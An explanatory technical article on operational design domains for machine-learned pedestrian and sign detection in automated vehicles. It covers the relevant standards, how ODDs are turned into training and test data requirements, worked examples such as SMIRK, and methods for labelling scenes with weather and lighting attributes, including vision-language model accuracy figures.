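# Operational design domains for machine-learned driving perception and the coverage of training data

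## What is an operational design domain, and why must it be expressed in data?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers have designed an automated driving system to handle, including the roads, weather, light, speeds and surrounding traffic. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also defines the six levels of driving automation, gives the commonly accepted definition: the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, using only prescribed roads. Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which can bring the vehicle to a safe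 stop by themselves, both have ODDs, while only a Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could.

The ODD is a property of the system, and it changes when engineers change the sensors or the software. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. If a shuttle cannot drive in snow and its operator runs it in a city with ten snowy days a year, snow is in the TOD but outside the ODD. The international standard for writing ODDs, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is a little confusing about how the two domains relate. It states that the TOD will "often" be wider than the ODD, but a few lines later it states that the ODD of any system working in a TOD should in general cover all of it. The first statement seems to describe practice and the second a requirement. Where the TOD is wider,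 ISO calls for extra safety measures, chiefly a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. The manoeuvre only works if the boundary is objective enough for a machine to check, so "light rain" needs a figure, such as less than 2.5 mm of rain per hour.

### Writing the conditions down

Standards break the conditions into attributes, each of which is one property, such as rainfall or road type, and the values it may take. ISO 34503 sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery elements stay in place and include road types, lane markings, junctions, tunnels and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles such as fog or dust, illumination, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the standard's British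 forerunner, written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), gives numerical bands for many attributes. Rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy up to 50 mm/h. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, night means less than 1 lux, and "low-ambient" light is in between. These bands are conventions, and Khastgir lets users choose other bands for rain. BSI has since replaced the document with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard. The ISO standard also has a rule that is important for data. An ODD that includes a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so one that allows "rainfall" without further limits also allows cloudbursts.

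The example from here on is a pedestrian detector that uses a forward-facing camera. It is meant for urban roads at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and up to moderate rain. Its ODD can be written as the following list of attributes.

| Group | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Urban distributor and local roads |
| Environment | Illumination | Day, night, and the low light between them |
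| Environment | Rainfall | None, light or moderate (up to 7.6 mm/h) |
| Environment | Snowfall, fog | None |
| Dynamic elements | Road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, motor vehicles |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 50 km/h |

Each row is a test that comes out true or false at a given time and place. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) builds a formal definition on such tests. Shakeri finds SAE's wording ambiguous because it leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined. In the stricter definition Shakeri proposes, all the attributes with all their possible values span an operational domain, and the ODD is a subset of that domain defined by a finite list of statements. Each statement consists of an attribute, a comparison sign and a value, as in "rainfall ≤ 7.6 mm/h". Shakeri notes that the set of situations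 the list describes may still be infinite.

The same attributes divide the domain into strata. A stratum is the part of the domain, or of a dataset, that shares given attribute values, such as "night and moderate rain". With three kinds of light and three of rain, the example has nine strata, and dividing it by road type, speed or other attributes would add more.

### What the detector produces, and how to score it

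The detector takes in a camera image and returns rectangular boxes, each marking a supposed pedestrian and carrying a confidence score. Engineers compare these boxes with those that human annotators have drawn around the real pedestrians. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, the shared area is 4,000 square pixels, the combined area is 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67.

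A tester then sets a minimum overlap, often 0.5, for a pedestrian to count as found. The miss rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to report. A detector that finds 92 out of 100 has a miss rate of 8%. Many papers instead give recall, which is one minus the miss rate. A false positive is a reported pedestrian where there is none, such as a box around a figure on a bus-shelter poster. A badly placed box can produce both errors. If the box above had been 20 pixels off, the IoU would have been 0.43, and the tester would have recorded both a missed pedestrian and a false positive.

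If the vehicle acts on boxes with low confidence scores, it misses fewer people but brakes more often for false positives, such as posters of people. A miss rate therefore means little without the overlap threshold and the number of false positives.

### Why the results depend on the data

Such a detector is a deep neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled images, not from rules that engineers write. During training, engineers show the network images from a training set, measure how far its boxes are from the annotators' boxes, and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They use a separate validation set to choose between versions of the network and to decide when to stop training. They keep the test set apart until the end, then use it to estimate how well the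 finished detector works.

Training and test images must be kept separate because a network can do very well on images it has trained on and badly on new ones. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of such problems from the car supplier Bosch, describes how easily this separation fails. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test result will look better than it should. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city to only one of the sets. Repeated testing on the same withheld images also lets information about them leak into development.

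Even a clean test usually assumes that the training and test images are independent and identically distributed. This means that the choice of one image does not depend on the others, and that all of them come from one distribution, with the same mixture of scenes in the same proportions. If the operating data also come from that distribution, the miss rate on the test set estimates the miss rate on the road, within sampling error. A detector often still works on data from a different distribution, but the test result no longer shows that it will.

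The overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates in the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of the pedestrians, so a change in the mixture alone can alter it substantially. For example, a detector might miss 2% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 20% at night in moderate rain (invented figures). If 95% of the test pedestrians appear in dry daylight and 5% on rainy nights, the overall miss rate is 2.9%. If the vehicle goes into service where 70% appear in dry daylight and 30% on rainy nights, the same detector misses 7.4%. As long as the rates within each stratum hold, an engineer can recalculate the overall rate for a new mixture.

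Recalculation does not help when the images inside a stratum change. According to Abrecht and colleagues, this can happen because of a different camera, different image processing, an aging sensor, or a new type of road user, such as electric scooter riders. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, and a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The wording of an ODD may be the same before and after such a change.

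### Limits by design and limits by example

The camera that supplies the detector's images is an ordinary component whose limits follow from its design. Lens aperture, pixel size and exposure time largely determine how little light it needs for a usable picture. An optical engineer can calculate this minimum before anyone builds the camera, then confirm it by measuring at a few light levels, because the picture gets worse gradually as the light fades.

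The detector's limits depend largely on its training examples. Its architecture does not show whether it will find a person under an umbrella at night, because that depends on what the training set contained and which features of those images the network came to rely on. Abrecht and colleagues write that the properties of a network "emerge after training". Design also matters, since no amount of data will recover a distant pedestrian who covers three pixels, and engineers choose the network's structure and the error measure that training reduces. But those choices do not fully determine the detector's behavior, and two networks with the same average score can fail on quite different images. A few measurements can establish the camera's limits but not the detector's, because small changes that preserve an image's meaning can change the detector's output a lot.

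An operational design domain (ODD) has to be expressed in data because editing its written text does not change a machine-learned detector. If an engineer changes "light rain" to "moderate rain" in the specification of a conventional component, someone can check the design against the new figure. The same edit to a pedestrian detector's ODD alters none of the detector's parameters and provides no evidence that it works in moderate rain. The edit has an effect only when someone collects images of pedestrians in moderate rain, trains the detector on some of them and tests it on others. ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers this step from written conditions to data.

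### One phrase, very many images

An operational design domain (ODD) is hard to express in data because it is a description in words and a few numbers, while the detector receives pixels or, from lidar (a laser scanner), a cloud of measured points. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million values, and a practically endless number of such images fit the description "night, moderate rain, urban road". They might show wet asphalt reflecting headlights, drops on the lens, a dark coat against a dark hedge, or a child half hidden by a parked van.

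Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two distributions. The ODD distribution describes how often each kind of weather, road feature and road user occurs in the world. The sensor data distribution describes the resulting pixels or points, and it differs between sensors even when the ODD is the same. They conclude that nobody can specify the contents of a dataset in full. The ODD can still guide the strategy for collecting data, and recording in many real situations should pick up the small details that no list mentions.

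An attribute can still be ambiguous when it is given as a number. Khastgir notes that rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so a figure in mm/h depends on the time and area over which it is averaged, and the rain at the vehicle's exact position may be much heavier. The effect on sensors may also depend on drop size. Two camera recordings both labelled 5 mm/h can therefore look quite different.

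### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset's coverage is how well it spans the domain, and the word has two main senses. The first is completeness, which means that the dataset contains examples of every relevant condition or combination of conditions. The dataset in the running example is incomplete if no picture shows a pedestrian at night in moderate rain. The second is representativeness, which means that conditions occur in the dataset in the same proportions as in operation. If a tenth of the pedestrians the vehicle meets are out at night, about a tenth of those in the dataset should be too.

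A dataset can have either quality without the other, and improving one can worsen the other. Suppose that one pedestrian in 200 appears at night in moderate rain. A representative set of 20,000 pedestrians then includes about 100 of them, which may be too few to train on and gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate in those conditions. Adding several thousand more would provide enough examples, but the dataset would no longer be representative. Abrecht and colleagues see a legitimate purpose in such oversampling. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, whereas risk is frequency multiplied by severity, so a rare event with grave consequences should get more weight than its frequency alone would give it. To estimate the overall miss rate on the road, an engineer must then weight the miss rate in each set of conditions by the real share of pedestrians who appear in them.

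Both terms depend on the attributes someone has chosen to list. The table above has no row for umbrellas, dark clothing or glare from wet asphalt. A dataset can fill all nine strata of light and rain and contain hardly any examples of these, so the conditions where the detector works may differ from the documented ones.

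## How is an ODD turned into requirements on training and test data?

To turn an ODD into data requirements, engineers first work out what the perception function must achieve for the vehicle to be safe, then restate it in terms that fit a neural network, such as a maximum miss rate in stated conditions. They use this to write requirements on the data, collect and label images, check the images against the requirements, and record which part of the ODD each dataset supports. They usually repeat some of these steps, because after a failed test they may have to collect more images or narrow the ODD.

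The main guidance follows roughly this order. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, builds a safety case for a learned component in six stages. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The third stage deals only with data, and ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also has a clause on data. Two published examples go through the steps in detail. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the ISO document to a traffic-sign detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator.

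### From the ODD to a requirement on the detector

The derivation starts with what can go wrong on the road. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for no reason, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case and can do nothing about ghost braking. Both kinds of error therefore need a limit.

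The ODD supplies many of the numbers used to calculate the requirements. The pedestrian detector in the running example works at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 26 metres to stop. Another half second for the software to confirm the pedestrian over several frames adds 7 metres, so a detection range of 40 metres leaves a small margin. Rain increases the range needed by lengthening the braking distance, apart from any effect it has on the images. SMIRK must recognise a pedestrian once the radar estimates less than four seconds to a collision. At 70 km/h, the top speed in its ODD, the vehicle travels 78 metres in four seconds, and several of SMIRK's requirements apply out to 80 metres.

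Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the vehicle will pass in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the requirement for a single frame can be looser, and Hawkins requires correct detection in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The document does not include the permitted number of misses, so readers cannot retrace the calculation that led to 95%.

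A detector can meet a per-frame limit on misses and still fail a per-sequence one, as SMIRK's requirements show. One requirement limits the miss rate to 7% within 50 metres. Another requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses no pedestrian in more than one frame. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector that just met the 7% limit would miss two or more frames in about 4% of sequences, four times the 1% allowed. To meet the sequence requirement, it would need a miss rate near 3%. Real misses tend to cluster, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the actual figures would differ.

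The engineers then restate the requirement in the terms used to score a network. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses, false positives and the placement of boxes, and requires at least 0.90. A second requirement extends this to a list of conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and signs that are partly hidden or damaged. A combined score is convenient, but a detector can reach 0.90 with few misses and many false positives or the other way round, and Hawkins accepts that someone has to justify the threshold against the original safety requirements. For the pedestrian detector it is clearer to keep the limits apart:

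*In each combination of light and rain that the ODD allows, the detector shall miss no more than 3% of pedestrians within 40 metres in single frames, at an IoU of at least 0.5 and with no more than one false positive per 1,000 images.*

The false-positive limit is the one SMIRK uses. The requirement applies "in each combination" because, under a limit on the overall miss rate, good results by day could offset bad ones on rainy nights.

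### What the dataset must contain

Hawkins et al. and Borg et al. both group their data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevant data show conditions inside the ODD and come from a sensor like the vehicle's. SMIRK's training data therefore leave out heavy snow, which is outside its ODD. Balanced data have enough examples of each class, including rare ones, and accurate data have correct labels.

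ISO/PAS 8800 has a longer list, with nine properties according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2025): accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means keeping training data separate from test data. Even if a team never splits a video between the two sets, it can break independence by recording both on the same streets in the same weather.

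ISO also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset itself. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one method, the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. For the pedestrian detector, "no" might give "no pedestrians at night in moderate rain", and "wrong" might give "boxes around umbrellas instead of people". The team asks what the vehicle would do after training on such data and writes a requirement to prevent it. The team can find only the gaps that its members think of.

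Balance conflicts with representativeness, so each requirement has to specify which dataset it applies to. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a list of 44 recommendations from French rail, aerospace and automotive engineers, allows training data to over-represent difficult or critical situations. It recommends testing operational performance on data that contains each condition in the proportion expected in service, and testing hard cases separately. Hawkins makes the same distinction, balancing the development data but not the verification data.

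The following requirements for the pedestrian detector put these ideas into a form that someone can check.

| Subject | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The test set shall contain at least 1,000 pedestrians within 40 m in each of the nine combinations of light and rain, from at least 50 separate drives. | A script counts pedestrians and drives, using the light level and rain rate stored with each image. |
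| Sensor | All test images shall come from the production camera, at its mounting height and with its image processing. | A script compares the stored camera model, software version and calibration with the vehicle's specification. |
| Labels | Every pedestrian within 40 m shall have a box that holds the whole person and is at most 10% larger in either dimension than the smallest such box. | A second annotator redraws a random sample. The team rejects the batch if more than 1% of boxes are missing or too large. |
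| Splits | No drive and no street shall supply images to both the training set and the test set. | A script compares drive numbers and GPS tracks and searches for near-identical images. |
| Proportions | In the overall miss rate, each combination shall have a weight equal to its expected share of pedestrians in the operating area. | An engineer recalculates the shares from local weather records and pedestrian counts. |

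The sensor row matters because the camera affects how large a person appears in the image. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, an adult 40 metres away is about 70 pixels tall. A wider lens makes the same person appear smaller, and a detector that finds people at 70 pixels may not find them at 40 pixels. Cappi and colleagues' first recommendation is that the equipment used to collect the data should be as close as possible to the equipment used in operation.

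### Where the guidance has no numbers

The 10% limit on box size comes from SMIRK. The 1,000 pedestrians, the 50 drives and the 1% rejection limit are illustrative, and the guidance does not supply such numbers. ISO explains in its introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own argument that its risk is acceptable. Cappi and colleagues want every operating situation "sufficiently represented" and admit that it is hard to determine how much data this takes. They give a formula that relates the size of a test set to the confidence one can have in the error rate measured on it, but no similar formula for training data.

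The requirements in the worked cases do not include counts either. Hawkins requires images "sufficiently representative" of the vehicle's camera. Borg and colleagues saw the problem with "sufficient" and removed it from the requirements they adapted from earlier work, but the replacements, such as "the complete range of environmental factors", also lack a count.

One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues sets a minimum of 10,000 training and validation images, all fully annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. This check is easy to automate, but 10,000 annotated images of sunny afternoons would pass. Reviewers are also supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, which is the hard part and can't be done by counting files. Another sample requirement allows annotated pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the body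 is hidden, with test cases at 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. The limit is precise, but it excludes pedestrians whom the vehicle will still meet within the ODD, such as a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked van. Such a limit is safe only if another requirement specifies what the vehicle must do about these pedestrians.

European law is similarly general. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Cars come under separate type-approval law, so these requirements do not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under that law.

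### Checking real datasets against the requirements

Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign, collected on German roads, for a vehicle that will drive on British roads. This mismatch makes the example useful, because the data fail to meet several requirements at first and the document records how the developers responded.

The camera differed from the one on the vehicle, but the developers accepted it because its performance was comparable and its resolution was identical. They removed German signs that Britain does not use. This met the written requirement that all signs in the images be British, but it could not add British signs that have no German counterpart. Another requirement was for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Warnings about particular wild animals were too rare, so the developers merged them into one class, and they discarded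 surplus speed-limit signs. Merging the warnings balanced the dataset, but it also meant that the detector no longer had to tell one animal from another.

The most demanding requirement is completeness, which means the data must include examples of each viable combination of the listed conditions. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, with three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, make 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes, there are more than 74,000 cells, too many for 52,000 images to fill. Many combinations are not viable, but Hawkins does not say how many remain. The reported check looks at single conditions and shows too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

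For verification, people outside the development team assembled a separate dataset with extra images at the extremes of each condition. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. That setting controls the software that adds haze to images, while the requirement describes fog as none, low, medium or high. Someone still has to decide how much real fog the result covers. Hawkins notes that such findings may lead the team to renegotiate the requirement, for example by limiting the vehicle to a maximum level of fog.

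SMIRK avoids most of these difficulties because its ODD is very narrow. It covers a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team also used a simulator, so it could generate exactly the scenes it wanted. It ran each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios that varied walking speed, direction and position, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed cones, cubes and other shapes that should not trigger the brakes.

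Even so, the data do not quite match the requirements. One requirement is that the data include pedestrians at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripts use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still, although the ODD includes stationary pedestrians. The camera car never moves while it records, although the ODD allows 70 km/h.

The team also used different pedestrian figures in different datasets, so that the detector could not pass by recognising a figure from training. Two men and one woman went into the development data, while the child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. This makes the test tough, but it also means that the datasets meet the requirement to include all types of pedestrian only when taken together, and the training set alone does not. A similar requirement for the pedestrian detector would have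 to include the words "in both the training and the test set". Otherwise, developers could meet it without training on a child.

A company other than the model's developer led the verification and reported results for all the verification data and for eight slices, such as pedestrians closer than 50 metres, runners, women and children. Most of the slices were tied to a numbered requirement. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulated data are especially weak as negative examples, because a simulator contains only a few of the things that a camera might mistake for a person.

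### Data at and beyond the boundary

Aviation engineers have gone further in sorting data by where it falls relative to the ODD. According to Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance with 72 objectives for approving systems with learned parts. The guidance treats a trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs as one "machine learning constituent". In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the constituent and the model inside it separate ODDs. Their work contributes to a certification standard that the aviation groups of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting.

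Their example is a learned component for take-off. The component's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's ODD starts at sea level, and the surrounding software must prevent the model from receiving inputs from lower altitudes. The same approach could work for a road vehicle. If the team had been unable to collect data on pedestrians at night in moderate rain, it could leave that combination out of the detector's ODD and have another part of the vehicle recognise it and respond, for instance by slowing down or handing over control.

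Kaakai and colleagues define six categories of data, which the table applies to the pedestrian detector.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Daylight, 3 mm/h of rain, 30 km/h |
| Edge case | One attribute at its limit | The same at 7.6 mm/h |
| Corner case | Several attributes at their limits together | 7.6 mm/h of rain at 50 km/h |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Snow |
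| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of a data error | Rain of 20 mm/h recorded as 2.0 |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed attributes, but a missing attribute would have excluded it | A dry road with a low sun shining into the lens |

Some corner cases cannot occur. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within the take-off ODD's limits on speed and altitude, but no runway lies that high, so Kaakai and colleagues count it as an outlier that the data need not cover.

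Edge and feasible corner cases need their own tests, because a model can do well in the middle of the domain and badly at its limits. Outliers need a detector for unfamiliar input, and they may also show that the ODD is wrong. For example, cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off, so a team that records such speeds in service has either met an aircraft it never meant to support or forgotten a requirement. Inliers are hard to spot because their values look ordinary. The best check is an independent source, such as a weather station near the road in the rain example.

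Novelty is the most troublesome category for anyone who relies on a written ODD, because the vehicle could recognise these cases while driving only if the engineers had already identified the missing attribute. Kaakai and colleagues therefore put most of the effort into finding the right attributes during development, and use checks on the model's outputs as a partial backup. They do not prove that their categories cover every possible input and leave that to later work.

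### The record that links data to the ODD

ISO requires traceability between dataset requirements and safety requirements, and Cappi and colleagues want the training and test sets to be traceable to the ODD. In practice, this means a chain of identifiers, which for the pedestrian detector might run from the rainfall row of the ODD to the 3% miss-rate requirement, then to the requirement of 1,000 pedestrians per combination, a numbered version of the test set, the drives that supplied its images, and the miss rate measured on those images. Cappi and colleagues also say that a team must be able to restore any data it has used, justify and log every change, and trace each annotation to the person who made it.

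The chain is useful when something changes. If a manager wants to raise the rain limit from 7.6 to 10 mm/h, an engineer can follow the chain forwards and find that the test set has no images above the old limit. If a rain gauge turns out to have been faulty for a month, the engineer can follow the chain backwards to find which images carry its readings and which combinations of light and rain have lost part of their evidence. Without the chain, the team would have to discard everything from that month or assume that the error did not matter.

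For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues publish a matrix that relates 12 requirements on the detector to 19 data requirements, but their text lists 20 data requirements. The matrix omits the requirement for both positive and negative examples. They say they included that requirement mainly to forestall questions from assessors. The omission is small, but it happened even in a system with one pedestrian and no weather. A commercial ODD would need a far larger matrix, and people would have to update it with every new dataset.

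Rabe proposes to automate much of this. An engineer describes the ODD in ordinary language, splits it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and turns these into a formal set of scenarios. The engineer then analyses an existing dataset along the same dimensions, so that software can find the images for each scenario and the scenarios for each image. Finally, the engineer removes images that aren't needed for any scenario and collects new ones for scenarios with too few. The work is a doctoral proposal, and the planned tests on public driving datasets have not yet been done.

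### How companies do it in practice

In several studies, researchers interviewed engineers about how they turn an ODD into data requirements. The studies are small, draw largely on the Swedish car industry and share some researchers, so they are better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they occur.

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of them at suppliers and car makers, and had a focus group of four vote on the resulting themes. They found that function developers, the engineers who build the perception and driving functions, often have little part in defining the system's operating context. Sometimes the person who writes the requirements has no direct contact with the person who implements them. Heyn and colleagues point out that the choice of training images also limits the context, often implicitly. A developer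 who never saw the discussion of rain may set the detector's real domain by picking a convenient dataset.

One interviewee derived the ODD from use cases, while another started with an ODD and then looked for use cases that fitted it. The interviewees also reported that assumptions about the context often go undocumented, which makes them hard to tell from facts later. They had no accepted way to show that an ODD is complete, and some teams respond by starting with a very narrow ODD and widening it slowly.

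Deriving data requirements from the requirements on a driving function is particularly difficult. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022 for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. Participants could often estimate how accurate perception must be for a function to work. They found it much harder to say how precise the annotations must be, since that depends on how the software uses them. One participant described a series of translations between teams in which "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another had received a clear and precise annotation specification from a client, but found that nobody could meet it with the images the client had sent.

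The same interviews describe a more practical use of the ODD. Engineers sort their recordings by its attributes, see where data are missing or the model does badly, such as at night or in snow, and collect more data there. This does not require a full derivation from safety requirements, which may be why it is easier. It can still be slow, because some scenes, such as those with animals, are rare and someone has to find them among the recordings. Heyn et al. (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. According to Habibullah and colleagues' summary, the study found unclear design domains and a lack of guidelines for selecting data.

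Traceability between the ODD, the requirements and the data can also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, a few months after ISO/PAS 8800 came out. They use "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when requirements change faster than anyone documents, tests and traces the changes. For example, if a team switches to a camera with a different resolution or field of view and updates the hardware specification but not the calibration and test documents, the record still links the ODD to data from the old camera. Retraining has a similar effect, because the model's behaviour moves away from the written requirements while the repeat tests are still pending.

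## How are recorded scenes labelled with ODD attributes, and how reliable are the labels?

The requirements for the pedestrian detector rely on a light level and a rain rate stored with each image, and errors in these values affect everything calculated from them. If dry images are tagged "rain", the dataset seems to contain more rain than it does, and the miss rate reported for rain is partly measured on dry images. To obtain these values, engineers can ask people to label the images, use vehicle signals and weather records, calculate simple statistics from the pixels, or have a trained model answer questions about the scene. They often combine several of these methods.

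### People, instruments and pixel rules

Engineers usually judge other labelling methods against human annotation. For *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production automated vehicles, trained annotators labelled lighting, weather, road surface and type of area from the images and the vehicle's path, and experts reviewed the labels. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) describes a more labour-intensive procedure, in which three people independently labelled 503,875 images for 12 attributes, making about 18 million judgements in total. Each label required agreement from at least two of the three.

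Voting removes careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when two datasets define a label differently. BDD100K, a large public driving dataset, labels a scene as snowy when there is snow on the ground. *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2025) uses the label only for falling snow. The pedestrian detector's ODD excludes snowfall, so under the BDD100K definition a team would throw out images of clear days after a snowstorm. Annotators also can't read a rain rate off an image. They can choose between low, medium and high intensity, but the ODD's limit is 7.6 mm/h.

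Instruments and maps are better for some attributes. The time and GPS position give the height of the sun, and a digital map gives the road type. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) supplies solar elevation, weather, road type and position with each of 100,000 frames from 14 European countries, while human annotators label whether the road is wet or covered with snow. Solar elevation is only a proxy for the lux values in an ODD, because a tunnel is dark even when the sun is high.

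Rain is harder to label because it changes quickly from place to place. *RoadSens-4M* (2025), a road dataset recorded with smartphones and cameras, gives weather conditions only for each day of recording, so it can't show whether it was raining in a particular frame. *Windshield wipers on connected vehicles produce high-accuracy rainfall maps* (Bartos, Park and colleagues, 2019) compared three finer-grained sources with dashcam video from three storms. Windscreen wipers were on in 93.1% of the rainy periods, while weather radar detected 89.5% of them and stationary rain gauges only 44.5%. The gauges missed more partly because they are often far from the vehicle and report five-minute averages. In dry periods, all three sources were right at least 96.7% of the time.

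Wiper speed was a poor guide to how hard it was raining, so wiper data can distinguish rain from dry weather but not moderate rain from heavy. Many cars also have an infrared sensor that measures how much light the windscreen reflects. According to *A Review of Detection and Removal of Raindrops in Automotive Vision Systems*, the sensor covers only a small patch of glass, and infrared light from outside interferes with it.

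Simple image statistics take little computation, and anyone can inspect the rule. An engineer might call an image "night" if its average brightness is below some threshold. Such rules can be unreliable for rare values. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used colour thresholds to label traffic lights. The rule agreed with human labels on 97.8% of 11,318 lights, but on the largest part of the test set it found only 42% of the yellow ones. Looser thresholds found 87% of them, but only 6% of the lights labelled yellow were yellow, because the rule also picked up red lights. Bao and colleagues left yellow to human annotators.

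### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It can do this "zero-shot", without training on the particular task, so adding an attribute to the ODD only requires a new question. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way. Its prompt lists four weather options: "rain and moisture", dusty, clear and snowy. There is no option for fog, and a wet road after a shower could count as rain, so the wording of the question can cause errors even if the model recognises the scene correctly.

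*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well such models recognise ODD attributes in general. The team, mainly from Volkswagen and the L3S Research Center in Hanover, added concepts to the ISO 34503 taxonomy to reach 232. These are 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", which are properties of the surroundings that can cause trouble, such as hard-to-read signs. The team chose ten public images for each concept, 2,320 in all, and counted an answer as correct if it included the main concept in the image. The table gives the percentage of images that each model got right.

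| Type of concept | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | 74 | 75 | 68 | 51 |
| Road markings | 68 | 72 | 62 | 46 |
| Signs | 74 | 72 | 67 | 57 |
| Trigger conditions | 69 | 72 | 65 | 26 |
| Weather | 72 | 69 | 77 | 32 |
| All concepts | 72 | 73 | 67 | 45 |

Llama was unreliable on rare markings and small road defects. Molmo, the weakest model, had trouble with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The weather scores are based on only 120 images, so Llama's lead over GPT-4o in that category is about six images.

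The prompt mattered more than the choice among the three best models. GPT-4o found 40% when given all 232 concepts in one list, and 73% when the researchers split the list among five "experts", each with step-by-step criteria, such as looking for visible precipitation before deciding on its type and strength. Asking the model to check its own answers reduced the score to 36%, and asking it to identify the type of road first reduced the score to 22%, because a mistake about the road carried over into later answers.

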